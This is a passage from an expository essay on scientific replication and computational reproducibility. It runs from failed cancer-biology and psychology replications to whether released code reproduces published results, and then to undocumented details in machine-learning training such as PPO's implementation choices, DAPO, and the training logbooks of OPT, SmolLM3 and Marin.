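Fuller instructions did not solve every problem. The project hired laboratories with the relevant skills, and outside experts reviewed each protocol before work began. Still, 51 of the 76 experiments that the laboratories started needed changes to the agreed protocol, and the teams could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. They completed 50 of the original 193 experiments.

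Errington and colleagues distinguish between an experiment that gives a different result and one that never gets far enough to give a result. One study claimed that killing blood-vessel cells that grow out of the tumour itself makes the tumour shrink. To test this, the replication team first had to get a particular gene working in at least 80 per cent of the tumour cells. They could not, even with new materials and the original authors' advice, so they stopped. The failure may cast some doubt on the original methods, but it did not test the claim about tumours.

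Like the pulses in the gravitational-wave detectors, such intermediate checks let a team find out whether its set-up is working before anyone looks at the disputed result.

### How much does one failure count?

An example with invented numbers shows why the skill of the second team matters so much. Suppose a reader thinks a published result is equally likely to be true or false. If it is false, a second team will still appear to confirm it 5 per cent of the time, by luck. If it is true, the team will succeed with probability s, which depends on its competence. After one failure, the probability that the result is true is

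0.5 × (1 − s) / [0.5 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × 0.95]

| Chance that the newcomer succeeds if the result is true (s) | Belief after one failure | Belief after one success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.86 |

If a competent newcomer fails to replicate a result, the reader has little reason left to believe it, but a weak newcomer's failure barely lowers that belief. A success by either is strong evidence for the result, because a false result seldom replicates by luck. This fits Crotty's view that a successful replication means something, but that a failed one doesn't immediately invalidate the original. Still, seven or eight independent failures by weak newcomers would lower belief about as much as one failure by a competent newcomer. The failures would not be independent if every newcomer worked from the same paper and missed the same unwritten step.

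Readers seldom know how competent the newcomer is. If they think the two values of s are equally likely, they should use the average, 60 per cent, and one failure then lowers their belief in the result to about 0.30.

How the failure should change their opinion of the newcomer depends on what they already believe about the result, which is the experimenters' regress again. Someone certain that the result is true thinks a competent team would rarely have failed, so they lower the probability that this team is competent from 0.5 to about 0.13. Someone certain that the result is false expected the failure anyway and has no reason to think less of the team. Both have reasoned correctly from the same experiment, but they now disagree about the team as well as the result. To make progress, they need evidence about s that doesn't come from the disputed result, such as whether the team can get an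 undisputed experiment of the same kind to work.

### When know-how becomes an excuse

Defenders of a result can always claim after a failed replication that s was low. A member of the Cancer Biology project, commenting on Crotty's article, called this the "good hands" argument and thought it was terrible. He argued that if a cell marker really exists, several methods should detect it, and that a marker only one person can find with one technique is useless. The stirring case suggests that he was too quick to dismiss a hidden difference. But he was right that the lower the success rate a defender claims for competent strangers, the less useful the finding is to them, even if it is true.

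A difference that people notice only after they see the result is also suspicious. The Cancer Biology project tested a drug on cells from a bone cancer called Ewing's sarcoma. It could not get all the original cell lines, and the expert reviewers raised no concerns when it proposed to use others from the same disease. After the replication failed to find a statistically significant effect, reviewers argued that the different cells might explain why. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although it was identical to the original study's. Errington and colleagues agreed that the different cells were a possible explanation that someone should test, but refused to call the result inconclusive.

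Psychologists have tried to measure whether know-how makes a difference. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated a classic experiment from terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the thought of death by defending their view of the world. In the original study, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. The replication involved 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants. Some laboratories, chosen at random, designed their own version from the published method without expert advice. The others followed a procedure that included detailed advice and informal tips from several of the original authors.

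Neither group found the effect, so the project could not show whether advice helps. It was meant to compare s, the chance of success when the result is true in the worked example, with and without the authors' help. If there is no effect to find, replications fail with or without good advice. The researchers called their results "non-diagnostic" on this question.

The project's result is some evidence against the original finding, since the replication failed even with expert help. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalysed the data under many choices about which participants to include, and found evidence against the effect under most of them. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) also reports a failure to replicate.

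The original finding can still be defended. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff note that one original author would not have run the study when they did, in the months before and after the 2016 American presidential election. They also admit that the advice may have missed whatever expertise mattered. But a later project with 22 laboratories, *Registered Replication Report*, replicated a different finding from the same theory, that prompting people to think about death brings death-related thoughts to mind. Ordinary laboratories can apparently produce the first step in the theory, so it is somewhat harder to blame the failure to produce the second on a lack of skill.

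*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation more directly. It revisited ten studies from an earlier replication project whose original authors had expressed concerns about the replication designs before anyone collected data. Only one of the ten had produced a statistically significant effect in that project. The researchers revised the protocols, had experts review them, and ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories, typically with over a thousand participants per study.

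The median effect, measured by the correlation r (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), was .37 in the original studies, .04 with the earlier protocols and .05 with the revised ones. So the revisions made almost no difference. With all the evidence combined, including the original studies, the effects were on average 78 per cent smaller than first reported.

This is fairly strong evidence that the flaws the experts could point to were not what made these ten replications fail, because the experts made their complaints in advance and fixing the problems did not bring back the effects. It is weaker evidence about skills the experts could not put into words, since their knowledge reached the laboratories through written protocols. Like Many Labs 4, it also can't show that expertise never matters, because if most of the true effects are close to zero, even a perfect protocol would find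 little.

Other attempts to find an effect of expertise have given mixed results. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* examined 100 replications of five psychology studies and found that laboratories led by more accomplished researchers did not get larger effects. In one of the five, the less experienced researchers were the ones who found evidence for the original claim. But a researcher's standing in the field is a crude measure of skill at a particular experiment.

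*A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* reports contrary evidence. It reanalyzes the large project from which Many Labs 5 took its studies, where the replicators had rated beforehand how much expertise each study would need. The studies that needed at least moderate expertise mostly had replication effects near zero, with a few much larger ones, while the easier studies did not show this pattern. Missing know-how could explain the difference, but so could a tendency for complicated experiments to give false original results, since they offer more ways to go wrong.

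### Agreeing on the test in advance

Psychologists who replicate studies know about this ambiguity. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues followed 16 Dutch replication projects and found that they involved tacit skill. One research assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress, and did so by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants, so that they knew how it felt.

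Many of the teams wrote down their procedure and criteria for success before collecting data, to prevent arguments about whether they had done the experiment properly. They often asked the original authors or other experts to approve the plan. In one project, the original study reported that 98 per cent of participants behaved as predicted. The team debated whether to require 75 per cent or only 50 for a successful replication, and chose 75 partly because they thought reviewers would prefer it. The number was somewhat arbitrary, but because it was set in advance, nobody could adjust it to suit the result.

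This still left room for disagreement. One project with many laboratories met its criteria in most but not all of them. Some members thought in hindsight that the criteria had been too strict and that the study had really replicated everywhere, while another insisted on reporting what they had registered. Some teams that failed to find an effect ran extra analyses to see whether it would appear under special conditions. Few drew any conclusion about the underlying theory. One researcher was still sure the effect existed and thought they just couldn't show it in the laboratory.

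So agreeing on a test in advance can settle whether a replication succeeded without settling whether the original claim is true. This works best when the original team also says beforehand what a competent newcomer should be able to achieve, and how often. A visit, as Bissell suggests, can supply the missing skill, but *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* warns that original authors may badly want the replication to succeed, and that this could subtly influence the results. It might be safer for the newcomers to learn the technique from the original authors on an undisputed case, and then do the disputed experiment alone.

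Released code allows a similar check without a visit, because an outsider can first try to reproduce the published number. If that works, the outsider's set-up is probably sound, and a different answer on new data is harder to blame on a mistake in installing or running the program. The original number may still be wrong, and the check requires the released program to run, which is far from guaranteed.

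## How often does released code run and give the published result?

In the best recent tests, researchers who had the code and data for a paper reproduced its published result, or came close, about nine times in ten. In another recent test the rate was closer to one in seven, and many papers have no working code to test. Knowing how far people get without the code helps in judging how much difference it makes.

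### Rebuilding from the paper alone

Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher, wrote other people's algorithms from scratch, mostly for his own software library. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reviewed his records of 255 papers that he had first tried to reimplement between 2012 and 2017. He left out any paper whose code he had looked at before he succeeded. He counted an attempt as a success if his program confirmed at least three quarters of the paper's claims. He allowed some leeway, so a 300-fold speed-up was enough to confirm a claim of 700-fold. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent.

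Raff then checked which of 26 features correlated with success. He was more likely to reproduce papers that stated their hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), had more tables, or had fewer equations per page. Readability had the strongest link to success. He measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a full program, and he reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once. This measure is partly circular, since he would also reread a paper that he was having trouble reproducing. He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one.

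Raff found that papers whose authors had released code were not significantly easier to reimplement. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), he recalls that when he presented this at a conference, half the commenters had been certain there would be a link, and half thought it obvious that there would be none. Raff never ran any released code, so the result does not show whether such code is useful. It suggests only that authors who share their code do not write papers that are much easier to follow.

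Raff also emailed questions about 50 of the papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. The 50 papers were probably harder than average, since he reproduced 68 per cent of the other 205. Replies therefore seem to have helped a great deal, as telephone calls helped the laser builders. However, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. Raff adds that getting a reply may have made him try harder.

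The figure of 63.5 per cent comes from Raff's attempts alone, the longest of which took four and a half years, on and off. He considers it a lower bound, because specialists might succeed where he failed. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues think it is probably too high, because implementing each method would have prepared him for similar ones. But Raff's success rate did not change significantly over the years, so practice may not have mattered much.

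### Adding the code

Gundersen and colleagues tested the value of shared code more directly. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed new data or special hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the authors. If the authors had shared code, the team ran it and wrote any missing parts. If only the data were available, the team wrote the whole program from the paper's description.

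| What the authors had shared | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The team therefore at least partly reproduced 86 per cent of the seven papers with shared code and 33 per cent of the fifteen without it. With so few papers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if shared code made no difference (Fisher's exact test). The team fully reproduced five of the seven papers with shared code and one of the fifteen without it, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

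Full success was not a very demanding standard, though, because it required agreement with the paper only on the experiments the team completed. The team never completed all the experiments for a paper that had shared its code, and one of the five full successes rests on a single experiment out of ten. Authors who share code may also be more careful researchers, which would explain part of the gap.

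Gundersen and colleagues were surprised that badly documented or incomplete code did not go with failure, and concluded that sharing code matters more than tidying it up, but their data can't really show this. Only a paper with code can have badly documented code, and the team reproduced six of the seven papers with code. By the same reasoning, leaving out the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) would look helpful, because the team reproduced all four papers that left it out. Problems with data did go with failure. The team could not reproduce any of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one described, or any of the four that did not explain how the data was divided for training and testing. But most of these papers must have had no code, and papers without code usually failed anyway.

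The 86 per cent figure is rough, even for machine learning, because other small tests of machine-learning code give different rates. *CORE-Bench* (2024) counts 28 attempts from a 2022 reproducibility challenge in which people had both code and data. Eighteen attempts reproduced all the main claims, and the other ten reproduced only some. Gundersen and colleagues also cite a team that reproduced only two of eight papers on language processing from open code and data.

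### Tests in other fields

The best recent large test, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), drew a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. The papers' authors had made data available for only about a quarter of them. Analysts tried to reproduce results from 143 papers, rebuilding the data for some of them from public sources such as a census. They called a match precise if every statistic came out the same, and approximate if every statistic came within 15 per cent of the published value, or within 0.05 for p-values.

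The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the final figures. With the original data and code, analysts matched 91 per cent of papers at least approximately and 77 per cent precisely. When they had to rebuild the data, they matched 38 per cent at least approximately and 11 per cent precisely. The accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, in which the counts differ slightly, also gives results for about 22 papers where analysts had the authors' data but wrote the code themselves. They matched 73 per cent of these at least approximately and 43 per cent precisely. Having the authors' data thus nearly doubled the rate of at least approximate matches. Adding the code raised that rate less but made precise matches much more common.

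Social scientists with only the data did far better at reproducing published results than Gundersen's team did with AI papers. One plausible reason is that many statistical analyses take only a sentence or two to specify, while training a neural network involves many more choices.

Success rates in other tests range from nearly the same to a small fraction of that, partly because testers allow different amounts of repair. *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (2025) cites two studies of notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output. A computer ran each notebook without human help, and only 24 per cent in one study and 11.6 per cent in the other finished without errors. A person could probably have fixed some of the rest by installing a missing library.

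Journal policy probably matters too. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), researchers reproduced more than 85 per cent of the claims in 110 articles, all from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* (2026) describes an in-house review at one political science journal. The code ran easily without error for only four of 24 papers, and for 58 per cent it gave results that differed from the published ones.

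The success rate was also low in software engineering, where one might expect the best code. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that 40 of 100 packages ran in full and another 24 ran in part, but only 14 gave the published results. Eight of those worked without changes. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) reviews several other fields and finds that code often fails to run, but that most results match when it does. The software-engineering packages do not fit this pattern. Of the 40 that ran in full, 12 gave different results and two gave none. For another 12, nobody could tell whether the results matched, because the instructions were missing or the output was unclear.

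### From a broken link to a wrong number

To run the code from a machine-learning paper, an outsider first has to find it. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, reviewed 918 AI papers from 2022 to 2024 and estimated that 70.5 per cent had published code. About 6.7 per cent of the links to code were already dead or led to an empty page. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to check over 50,000 papers from five large conferences. By their count, about 47 per cent of the 2025 papers had training or test code that their software could download. This figure is lower partly because they included purely theoretical papers, which Snelleman and colleagues left out. About a fifth of the 2025 repositories they downloaded contained neither kind of code, and some repositories have displayed "code coming soon"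 for over a year.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025, but their tables show a milder change. Sharing fell by about one to seven percentage points at four of the five conferences and rose slightly at the other.

Next, the outsider has to install the program's libraries. If the authors did not record the versions they used, the outsider will normally get the newest ones, in which a function may have been removed or changed. In *Position*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) surveyed the repositories linked from papers at major machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,008 from one 2024 conference, 95 per cent had a readme file, but only about 39 per cent had one of the two standard files that list a program's libraries. Some authors list them elsewhere, for instance in the files that turn a program into an installable package, which about a quarter of the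 repositories had. Automated tests, which would tell a newcomer whether the installation had worked, were rare. Wolter and Veeramacheneni did not run any of the code, so they could not measure how often these omissions stopped a program from working.

*From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to reproduce methods from computational social science. Missing files, broken dependencies and inconsistent instructions caused most of the errors in two of the three conditions. Participants ran into fewer of these errors when they worked in a standard, ready-made computing environment, while better instructions alone helped much less.

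A library change that doesn't cause a crash is more dangerous than one that does. *The reliability of replications* (2025) notes that the same data can come out differently when the software that reads them has changed. If one version of a program treated a blank cell as missing and the next treated it as zero, the column's average would change without an error message.

The data may also be missing, or available only in uncleaned form. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* reports that researchers in computational physics spent up to 40 hours on each of seven articles and only partly reproduced each one. They spent much of that time dealing with missing code or data, scripts that did not match the published methods, and software conflicts.

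Finally, the program needs the right settings. Gundersen and colleagues found five papers whose authors had released the method but not the scripts that ran the experiments. The team had to set up the experiments itself, but still reproduced four of the five papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that authors sometimes raise a score by combining the answers of several models, then leave this step out of the released code. An outsider can then run the code without errors and get a lower score than the published one.

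### Random seeds and the order of sums

Even with the right code, libraries, data and settings, two runs can differ. Training usually starts from a network filled with random numbers, which the computer generates from a seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, so Wolter and Veeramacheneni advise researchers always to fix the seed. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) cites an extreme case in which 16 identical training runs of LeNet5, a well-known small network, ended with accuracies from 8.6 to 99.0 per cent. If the network was choosing among ten digits, as in its original use, the worst run did no better than guessing.

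An outsider who runs the code with a fixed seed might get 99.0 per cent every time and never learn that another seed can give 8.6 per cent. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to regenerate, but someone has to try several seeds to find out whether the result came from a lucky one.

A fixed seed may not be enough either, because computers round. Double precision, a common format for numbers with decimals, keeps about 16 significant digits. The number 10¹⁶ + 1 needs 17, so the computer rounds it back to 10¹⁶, and the result of a sum then depends on its order:

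(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Neural networks add up very long lists of numbers, usually in low-precision formats that round more coarsely. Graphics processors split each list into pieces, add up the pieces at the same time, and then combine the totals. A different processor or library may split the list differently and, because of rounding, get a slightly different total. Each training step builds on the last, so a tiny difference can grow.

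Language models show the effect even without training. At a temperature setting of zero, a model should always choose the most probable next word, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. In a test published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026).

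In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, Horace He and colleagues say that a language model gives different answers to the same prompt mostly because the load on the server varies. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the model. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change how the results are rounded. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. The usual explanation was that many calculations run at once and finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the sums. The researchers showed that this is mostly wrong, because a typical run of a language model contains no step where the finishing order matters.

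The researchers rewrote the routines so that each sum ran in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, says full determinism takes about 34 per cent more computing. Outsiders can choose to accept this if they run the model on their own machines, but not if they reach it through a company's server, because the company decides how the server does its sums.

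### What a successful run proves

If an outsider runs the code and gets the published number, the code and data can produce that result. This rules out an error in copying the number into the paper and makes it less likely that the number was invented. The code could still contain a mistake, which every rerun would repeat. For example, Hicsonmez and colleagues mention programs that train on the same examples they later use for testing, which can inflate the score.

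A successful run also does not show that the finding is true. The project that included Miske's study also repeated the research in 164 papers with new data. According to the Center for Open Science, 49 per cent of them replicated, and the effects were on average less than half their original size. The project used different sets of papers for its different tests, so the 49 per cent is not directly comparable with the 91 per cent. However, when researchers combined the evidence, they found that the various measures of repeatability were only weakly related. Other researchers also reanalysed the data from the 110 economics and political science articles in different ways. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports that 72 per cent of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction.

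A successful run is also weak evidence that the person who ran the code understands it. Miske and colleagues found that for 63 per cent of the papers with both data and code, analysts could reproduce the findings with little effort beyond running the code. Raff avoided the authors' code partly because writing his own required him to work out each step. He argues that if nobody can get a result without the original program, the paper may have left out what made the method work.

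The package that makes a result easiest to regenerate also gives the receiver the least reason to learn how the program works. A receiver who wants to learn can still rewrite the program one part at a time, checking each new part against the original. Raff had no such check, and when his programs failed, he often could not tell which missing detail had caused the failure.

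## What do the paper and the code leave out of a machine-learning experiment?

Machine-learning papers often leave out small choices that readers can find only in the released code. But the code usually doesn't show why the team made a choice, what it had tried before, or how it noticed that a run was going wrong. Teams that train large models depend heavily on this knowledge, and some have begun to publish it in logbooks and long retrospectives.

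### The coding choices behind PPO

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its policy, the probability it gives to each action. Large adjustments are risky because the agent collected its data under the old policy, and those data may be a poor guide to a very different one.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, limits each adjustment with an expensive calculation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, uses a simpler rule called clipping. It looks at the ratio

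ρ = new probability of an action / old probability of that action

and stops rewarding the agent for pushing ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that worked well and had a probability of 0.5 gains nothing more from rising above 0.6. PPO usually beat TRPO, and researchers widely credited the clipping.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues examined the standard PPO code released by OpenAI. They found nine additions that the PPO paper omitted or mentioned only as side details. One divided the rewards by a running measure of their spread. Another gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The researchers then trained simulated robots using PPO and an earlier method, TRPO, with and without additions of this kind, and averaged the rewards of at least 80 agents for each figure.

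| Method | Additions | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Earlier comparisons had in effect tested PPO with the additions against TRPO without them, which gives PPO a lead of 501, 470 and 220 points on the three robots. If both methods have the additions, or neither does, PPO's lead shrinks by more than half on every robot, and TRPO wins two of the six comparisons. The comparison with additions slightly favors TRPO, because the researchers searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but gave PPO its standard ones. The comparison without additions doesn't have this problem, and PPO's lead still shrinks by more than half.

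The researchers also trained PPO without clipping. The humanoid did about equally well (831 without clipping, 806 with it), but the walker scored 2,867 without clipping and 3,292 with it, a gap larger than the margins of error. Clipping probably helps somewhat, though less than people had thought. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates the finding when it describes the results without clipping as indistinguishable from those of full PPO.

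Two years later, ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) gave a much longer list, with a link to the line of code for each detail. Thirteen details apply to every task, and the rest to particular kinds, such as Atari games or robot control. One is a constant that keeps the optimizer (the routine that adjusts the network's weights) from dividing by almost zero. OpenAI's code sets it to 10⁻⁵, while PyTorch, a popular software library, defaults to 10⁻⁸. The PPO paper doesn't mention the constant, so someone working from the paper alone could have matched it only by luck.

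Even the official code changed over time. On the Atari game Breakout, PPO scored about 275 in the original paper, 114 in the published benchmark of a later version, and 409 with the last version. Two libraries whose developers closely copied the last version report about 398 and 402, so copying its implementation choices was enough to get nearly the same score.

This was not enough to learn which choices mattered, and the post's writers did not try to find out. When a time limit cuts a game short, the official code acts as if the agent had nothing left to gain. The writers believed this was wrong but copied it to stay faithful to the original. They were much like the laser builders who copied the metal frame without knowing what it was for. Finding out which choices matter takes separate experiments. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Andrychowicz and colleagues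 trained 250,000 agents for one such study in 2021.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells students that the implementation is part of the algorithm. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) found similar overlooked implementation details in the code for OpenAI's first paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

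### From 30 points to 50

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In one experiment DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model anyone can download, in a similar way. The trained model scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics competition.

About two months later, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described how researchers at the company ByteDance and at universities in Beijing and Hong Kong tried to match this result. Their first run started from the same Qwen model but scored only 30.

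They had used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that DeepSeek had introduced. The model writes several answers to each question, 16 in this case, and a program gives each a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The training then favours answers that did better than the rest of their group, according to

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

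If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, A is zero for every answer, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Yu and colleagues looked for what was going wrong and added five changes, one on top of another.

| Change, in the order added | What it does | Score |
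|---|---|---|
| None | Uses GRPO in its basic form | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit instead of penalising them | 36 |
| Clip-higher | Gives unlikely words more room to become likelier | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalises answers gradually as they approach the limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Weights each word equally, so that long answers count for more | 42 |
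| Dynamic sampling | Replaces questions that the model gets all right or all wrong | 50 |

The second change is to PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO also uses. With ε at its usual value of 0.2, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a word at 0.9 has no effective limit. The model's answers to a question soon became almost identical, which left it little to learn from. The researchers therefore raised the upper limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one unchanged.

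The final model beat DeepSeek's score by three points with half as many training steps. DAPO is an unusually well-measured example of the gap between a published description and a working system, but the gains for individual changes are rough and depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes. One point is also less than a third of a question on the test. The researchers averaged each score over 32 attempts, but they do not report repeating the training with other random seeds, so the smallest gains could be luck.

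The study also doesn't show what DeepSeek did. Yu and colleagues trained on their own set of 17,000 problems and may have reached a similar score with different methods. They suggest only that DeepSeek's report may have left out critical details.

DAPO comes with its code and data, so an outsider can look up every change it makes to the training method. The paper also partly explains the reasoning behind each change. For example, it explains why the upper clipping limit had to rise, but not why it should be 0.28 rather than 0.25 or 0.35.

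### A choice and its reason

Some settings reflect only the original team's circumstances. In 2025 Marin, an open project based at Stanford that develops language models in public, trained a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Marin's retrospective, the program first processed 8,192 passages of text per step, then 7,680, then 8,192 again. The number changed because the team had three groups of processors for a while instead of four, and 8,192 is not divisible by three. An outsider who had only the settings could easily mistake them for a carefully tuned schedule.

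The reason recorded for a setting may not be the strongest one. Marin's models use a small penalty called z-loss, which keeps certain internal values from growing too large. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a list of experiments with their conclusions, records only that the penalty seemed harmless and that the team would use it. The retrospective gives a stronger reason: the penalty stopped a kind of runaway growth late in the training of a smaller model. Someone who wants to remove the penalty to simplify the program needs to know the second reason.

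The code also leaves out failed attempts. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a long account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a small language model. A published study had recommended that computer code make up 25 per cent of the training text. The team tried this, saw clearly lower scores on its tests of English, and settled on 10 per cent. An outsider who knew the published advice but saw only the final figure might well try 25 per cent again.

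Even strict definitions of openness do not require researchers to explain their choices. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) calls a model fully open if anyone could derive it from public data through public computing steps. It describes training as a network in which computations turn some files into others. A team could record its abandoned experiments as extra branches of this network, but it could also meet the definition without mentioning them or explaining any of its settings.

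### Meta's logbook

Meta made an early public record of these missing details in 2022, when it released OPT-175B, a model it had trained to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it would release all its notes on the work, including the full logbook. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that training took about two months on 992 graphics processors, and that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones. Lockwood calculates in *OPT-175B* that the job was running for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

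Sometimes the training itself went wrong. Engineers track the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text and should gradually fall. OPT's loss sometimes shot up and kept rising. The team would then go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lower the learning rate and continue training.

The engineers chose which copy to use by checking two other numbers. One was a scaling factor that keeps very small values from being rounded to zero, which they wanted to be at least 1. The other was the size of the signals in the model's last layer, which had to shrink after the restart point instead of growing without limit. Some of their other ideas failed. For instance, they switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

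The learning rate therefore followed a path that nobody had planned. An outsider could copy that path exactly, but a new run would probably have problems at different times, so the changes would be mistimed. The rule for choosing a restart point is more useful to an outsider than the path.

### The seed that two processors shared

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 384 processors for nearly a month. The loss was falling and test scores were rising. But after about a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the team noticed that the model was doing worse than its predecessor had at the same stage, although it was nearly twice the size and had better data.

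The team had already tested almost every difference between the two models. One exception was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a network between processors. The predecessor was small enough not to need it, but the new model did. The team had used it in every trial run at that size, so they had never compared results with and without it. When the team then trained a smaller model both ways, the version with tensor parallelism performed worse.

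The two processors had been using the same random seed, so the two parts of each split layer started with related random weights instead of independent ones. The team fixed this within a day of noticing it, essentially by adding each processor's number to the seed. It then restarted the training from the beginning and lost about 9 per cent of the planned run.

The corrected program includes a short comment that the seeds differ "to ensure diversity". But a reader will not learn from it that the loss curve had looked normal, or that the team caught the fault only because it could compare test results with those it had kept from partway through the predecessor's training. The next fault will probably be different, so a newcomer would gain more from the habit of making such comparisons than from the corrected line.

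### The spikes in Marin's loss

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had a more visible problem, with its loss repeatedly jumping up and then recovering. According to an informal account that Marin wrote during the work, when the team shared a chart of the loss, some people said the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine.

The team tried several remedies anyway:

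1. At about 56,400 steps it tightened the limit on a measure of how strongly each batch of text pulls on the weights, from 1.0 to 0.2.
2. At about 72,200 steps it began to cap any adjustment much larger than the recent average. It then accidentally switched the cap off for a few thousand steps, which may have made things worse.
3. It made the program skip steps with unusually large adjustments, a feature it modelled on the OLMo models.

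At around 80,000 steps the loss jumped and did not return to its previous level. The team rebuilt the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint, which stabilized training for a few thousand steps. It also tried a different optimizer, which looked promising at first but failed too.

Finally, the team added QK-Norm, a small component that rescales the two sets of numbers the model compares to determine which earlier words to use. The team restarted training from the copy saved at 80,000 steps, with this one change to the design. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

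An outsider who reads the final settings sees QK-Norm as one ordinary component among many and cannot tell that the run was failing without it. The settings are also misleading about how the team made the model, because about 42 per cent of the training took place before the team added QK-Norm. Training the same design with QK-Norm from the start would be a new experiment.

Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) summarizes the earlier remedies as having not helped. The retrospective reports more precisely that some of them reduced the spikes without eliminating them. That difference matters to a team that has to keep a troubled run going for another week.

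The code can also mislead, as a later episode shows. Marin's model did surprisingly badly on a set of school mathematics problems, scoring about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. This happened because the training data had included the test questions in a different format, which led the model to expect that format instead of the usual one. The team had already changed its program to drop the file with those questions, but the computers were still using an older stored copy of the data. Anyone who checked the program would have concluded that the training data did not include the questions.

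### Which kinds of tacit knowledge were missing?

Most of these omissions are relational, the kind that somebody could have told but did not.

| What was missing | Kind |
|---|---|
| PPO's optimizer constant | Relational. It was in the code all along |
| Training details in DeepSeek's report | Relational, if DeepSeek left them out |
| The shared seed | Relational, but nobody knew about it at first |
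| Recognising a fault from the look of a curve | Somatic in the broad sense, or relational |
| Judging whether the spikes mattered | Partly collective |

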